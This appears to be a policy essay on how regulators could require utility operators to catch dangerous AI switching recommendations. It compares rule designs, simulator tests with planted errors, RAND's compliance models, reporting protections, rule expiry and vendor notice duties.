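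The more likely problem is that the AI will take on larger tasks than the drafters expected. A rule written for a tool that suggests one breaker operation at a time could later apply to a tool that plans a whole day of outages. If the rule still required only one signature, the operator would be approving hundreds of steps at once. A rule should therefore either limit how much one approval can cover or require that operators be tested on plans as long as the ones they approve. The test's details would have to be easy to change without another three-year process.

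### One duty, three rules

The duty to approve switching recommendations could take any of the forms that CIP's drafters have argued over. The thresholds in the last column are only examples.

| | Prescriptive | Risk-based | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | An operator signs each AI recommendation before anyone carries it out | The utility assesses how bad recommendations could cause harm, then writes and follows a plan for reviewing them | In a simulator, operators reject at least 90% of dangerous recommendations and at most 5% of sound ones |
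| Scope | Every AI recommendation to operate a switch | Whatever the utility's assessment identifies as dangerous | Every control room where AI influences switching |
| Proof | The signed log | The assessment, the plan and records of following it | Test results |
| Violation | A missing signature | No plan, or a failure to follow it | Using the AI after failing the test |

The prescriptive rule is easy to audit, but its scope depends on what counts as a "recommendation". A vendor could design a screen that ranks three switching plans without recommending any, although operators would nearly always pick the first. The rule also treats a missing signature on a good recommendation as a violation and a signature on a disastrous one as compliance. Under NERC's risk-based enforcement, a few missing signatures would probably lead to a correction without a fine.

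The risk-based rule lets a utility put its effort where mistakes are most dangerous. The utility could require two people to approve any step that energizes a line after repairs, and only spot-check routine steps that the operator can easily reverse. But a careless utility could classify nearly everything as routine, and an auditor might have as little basis for objecting as under CIP-013. It would help for the auditor to ask which mistakes the AI has already made and where the plan deals with them. If the utility can't name any, the model may be unusually reliable, or the utility may not have looked for mistakes.

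The outcome-based rule tests whether operators stop dangerous actions, which is what the signature is supposed to achieve, so it applies however the vendor labels the advice. Fining a utility for a low score would discourage it from testing honestly. It would be more sensible to switch the AI off until the operators pass, and to fine the utility only if it keeps using the AI before then.

Critics could object that nobody knows whether operators can reach 90 percent. Healey cites a US precedent, the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required a 90 percent cut in car emissions before anyone knew how to achieve it. The necessary technology, the catalytic converter, followed in 1975. Carmakers needed a solution to keep selling cars, whereas a utility that can't pass a switching test can go without the AI, so the regulator has more room to start with a strict threshold. This holds only while the staff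 can still plan the switching themselves.

### A thousand signatures and forty planted errors

If the utility's log contains 1,000 approvals, all signed, the utility passes an audit of the prescriptive rule. But the log would look the same whether operators had studied every recommendation or none, and nobody knows how many of the 1,000 were wrong. An auditor could learn a little more from timestamps, because an operator who signs two seconds after a recommendation appears can hardly have checked it. But operators who knew that auditors looked at the times could wait a minute before signing.

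A test can answer the question directly. An examiner puts the operators in a simulator and mixes 40 recommendations that engineers know to be wrong with a larger number of sound ones. If the operators reject 10 of the 40, their catch rate is

10/40 = 25%.

Forty is a small sample, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard formula for the range, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

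With p = 0.25, n = 40 and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the Wilson score interval for the operators' catch rate is roughly 14 to 40 percent. Even at the top of that range, the operators would approve more than half of the dangerous recommendations. If the AI made ten dangerous recommendations a year, operators with a 25 percent catch rate would on average approve seven or eight of them. A control room can have a signed log and fail the test in the same month, which fits Green's objection that people often can't do the checking a policy assigns to them.

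The same test is much worse at telling a good team from a slightly weaker one. Suppose the pass mark is 36 out of 40. A team that catches 90 percent of dangerous recommendations on average would fail about 37 percent of the time, and one that catches 80 percent would pass about 8 percent of the time. A regulator could give a longer test to a team that narrowly fails, but wouldn't need one to conclude that a team that caught 10 has a serious problem.

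These calculations assume that each decision is independent. If the 40 errors are all variations on the same mistake, an operator who misses one will probably miss most of them, and the real uncertainty is larger than calculated. The examiner should therefore use different kinds of error and test several operators. The test also needs sound recommendations, because an operator who rejects everything would catch every error but make the AI useless. With 160 sound recommendations, the 5 percent limit in the example rule would allow eight wrongful rejections.

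Operators who know they are taking a test will probably be more alert than they are at four in the morning after months of good advice. A score of 25 percent may therefore overstate their usual performance, though an unfamiliar simulator could also make them do worse than usual. The examiner could make the test more realistic by hiding the errors among many more sound recommendations, but it would take longer. Reviewing 200 recommendations at three minutes each takes ten hours, or about $770 at FERC's rate for staff time. Reviewing 2,000 with the same 40 errors would take 100 hours. Building the simulator and writing believable errors would probably cost more than the staff time for either test.

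A result also applies only to the combination of model, screen and operators that the examiner tested. A new model may make fewer mistakes, but they may be harder to spot. Repeating the full test after every update would be expensive, so the utility could first run the updated model on the old switching problems and retest the operators only if its recommendations had changed substantially.

### RAND's compliance models

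In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US policy institute, considered how to make AI developers protect their models from theft, misuse and tampering. They drew on existing US security regimes, including NERC CIP, to design three compliance models, and added a fourth option that relies mainly on self-regulation. They did not test the compliance models, so the ways of gaming them in the table are guesses.

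| Approach | How it would work | Cost | Likely way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A law sets duties by the computing power used in training; officials inspect and test | The heaviest burden on developers, plus a specialist regulator | Train a model just below a threshold |
| Authorization for federal use | Accredited assessors examine developers whose models federal agencies use | Assessments before approval and after major updates | Describe a major update as minor |
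| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and publishes who meets them | A lighter burden, but probably weaker security | Vote for standards that every member already meets |
| Self-regulation with government help | Agencies share intelligence, expertise and testing | Little for developers; protection is uneven | Take part only where it is easy |

None of these approaches would be enough for a control room, because a model that nobody can steal or tamper with may still recommend opening the wrong breaker. The authorization approach is probably the easiest to adapt. Utilities would take the place of federal agencies and buy switching models only from vendors that an accredited assessor had approved. In RAND's version, an approval might last two years. The assessor could test how often the model gives dangerous advice, but each utility would still have to test whether its own operators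 catch that advice.

According to RAND's review of existing regimes, the Defense Department used to let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic protections such as a second login credential. A utility's signed statement that its operators review the AI's advice deserves caution for the same reason.

Testing everyone is difficult too. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, had such long delays that some agencies used services it hadn't approved. If an assessor took a year to approve each update to a switching model, utilities would have to keep using an outdated version or bypass the process.

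Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which regimes produce the best security, because little data on the covered companies' security is public. They conducted 17 interviews, relatively few of them with current employees of AI companies. Their ratings of the four approaches are therefore informed judgments rather than measured results.

### Exact rules at the bottom, tests on top

RAND's government-enforced model combines a baseline of exact controls for every covered developer with outcome-based standards for the riskiest models. A rule for switching could use the same structure. Its baseline would require that the AI's account can't operate a switch, that operators can turn the AI off, and that the utility saves enough data to rerun each decision. Control rooms that handle the most power would also have to pass the simulator test.

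Combining the approaches would give small utilities clear instructions and prevent large ones from satisfying the rule with signed paperwork alone. The baseline could also allow some flexibility, as the payment card industry's security standard does. That standard prescribes detailed controls but lets a company use an alternative if it can show that it meets the same objective.

The main costs would be the simulator, the scenarios and the operators' time. Utilities could share the simulator and scenarios, though a shared simulator might not match each utility's grid. The tests would also add to existing paperwork. Healey reports that in 2023, representatives of the finance sector told the White House that senior security staff spent 30 to 50 percent or more of their time on regulatory compliance. He suggests a safe harbor, under which companies that adopt better methods can skip specific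 checklist requirements. A utility that passed the simulator test might then no longer need to collect a signature for every routine switching step. It should still keep the data needed to rerun decisions, which software can record automatically.

A utility could game the test by choosing its best operators, training them on the planted errors or making the errors obvious. The regulator could prevent most of this by writing the scenarios itself and picking the shift at random. It would have to keep replacing the scenarios, because operators would tell each other about them.

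### Protection for people who report mistakes

An operator who approves a dangerous recommendation from the AI and catches the mistake in time may prefer to say nothing. The regulator would then lose its best source of information about how the AI fails in real use. NERC already closes most minor self-reported violations without a fine, but a company can't be sure it will avoid one when it decides whether to report.

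A rule could promise that nobody will be penalized for an honest mistake reported within, say, ten days. The promise shouldn't cover falsified records or a failure to fix a known problem. The rule should also invite reports of bad AI recommendations that operators caught. If 30 utilities used the same model and each caught one similar error, the regulator would see a pattern that the individual utilities might miss.

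The regulator would need engineers to read the reports, and it would give up some deterrence. Utilities could send hundreds of trivial reports to appear open, or wait until an audit was coming and then report all their problems at once. A ten-day limit that starts at discovery would do little to prevent that delay, because a utility can be vague about when it discovered a problem. Ending the protection once the utility receives its audit notice would work better.

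Companies that hide problems won't report them no matter what they are promised, so employees also need a safe way to report them. RAND's government-enforced model would let employees tell the regulator confidentially about falsified records or missing controls, and would forbid retaliation. A disgruntled employee could make a false report, but an inspector can check the claim before acting on it.

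### Rules that expire

An expiry date forces a regulator to reconsider a rule that may no longer fit the technology, but it can also leave the government unable to enforce the rule at all. Reviewers of the federal security program for chemical plants found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated the program's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some plants no longer considered it relevant. Then, in 2023, the program's legal authority expired, and the government could no longer enforce any of it.

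For AI, the safer approach is to permanently require that operators be able to catch dangerous recommendations, but to have the test's scenarios and pass mark expire after two years. If the regulator missed the deadline for replacing them, the old test would stay in force until a new one was ready. The regulator would have to update the test more often, and utilities would be less certain about what they will need to buy.

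If a rule lapsed completely, companies would have a strong reason to delay its renewal. Keeping the old test in force removes most of that incentive, though companies that found the test easy might still object to every replacement.

If the time horizons METR measures doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about 100-fold between reviews, even with reviews every two years. An expiry date can therefore supplement, but not replace, a rule that requires new tests after important changes to the model.

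### What vendors would have to do

A utility can't test an update it doesn't know about. A rule could require vendors to announce changes before they take effect, keep the previous version available and report serious errors to every customer using the same model. NERC's standards don't bind vendors. Lawmakers would have to extend the rules to them or leave utilities to negotiate these terms in their contracts, which would be hard for small utilities.

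Vendors would pass on some of the cost, and some vendors might stop selling to utilities. Keeping an old version is also a security risk, because it may contain flaws that the new one fixes. The utility would need the right to go back to the old version temporarily, with a deadline for replacing it.

Vendors may also refuse to disclose what a customer most wants to know. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but could redact any non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material.

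The assessment covered AI research, not utilities, but a similar arrangement could work for a switching model. An assessor would see the vendor's test results and tell utilities how reliable the model was and which evidence had to stay confidential. Utilities would have to trust the assessor, so the vendor shouldn't choose it.

A vendor could most easily game a notice requirement by sending constant notices about "performance improvements". The utility would have the notices on file but wouldn't know which ones mattered. The rule could instead require the vendor to run each new version of the model on a fixed set of switching problems and report how many recommendations changed. The vendor might then adjust the model to give the same answers on those problems, so the utility should also test it on some problems that it keeps secret.
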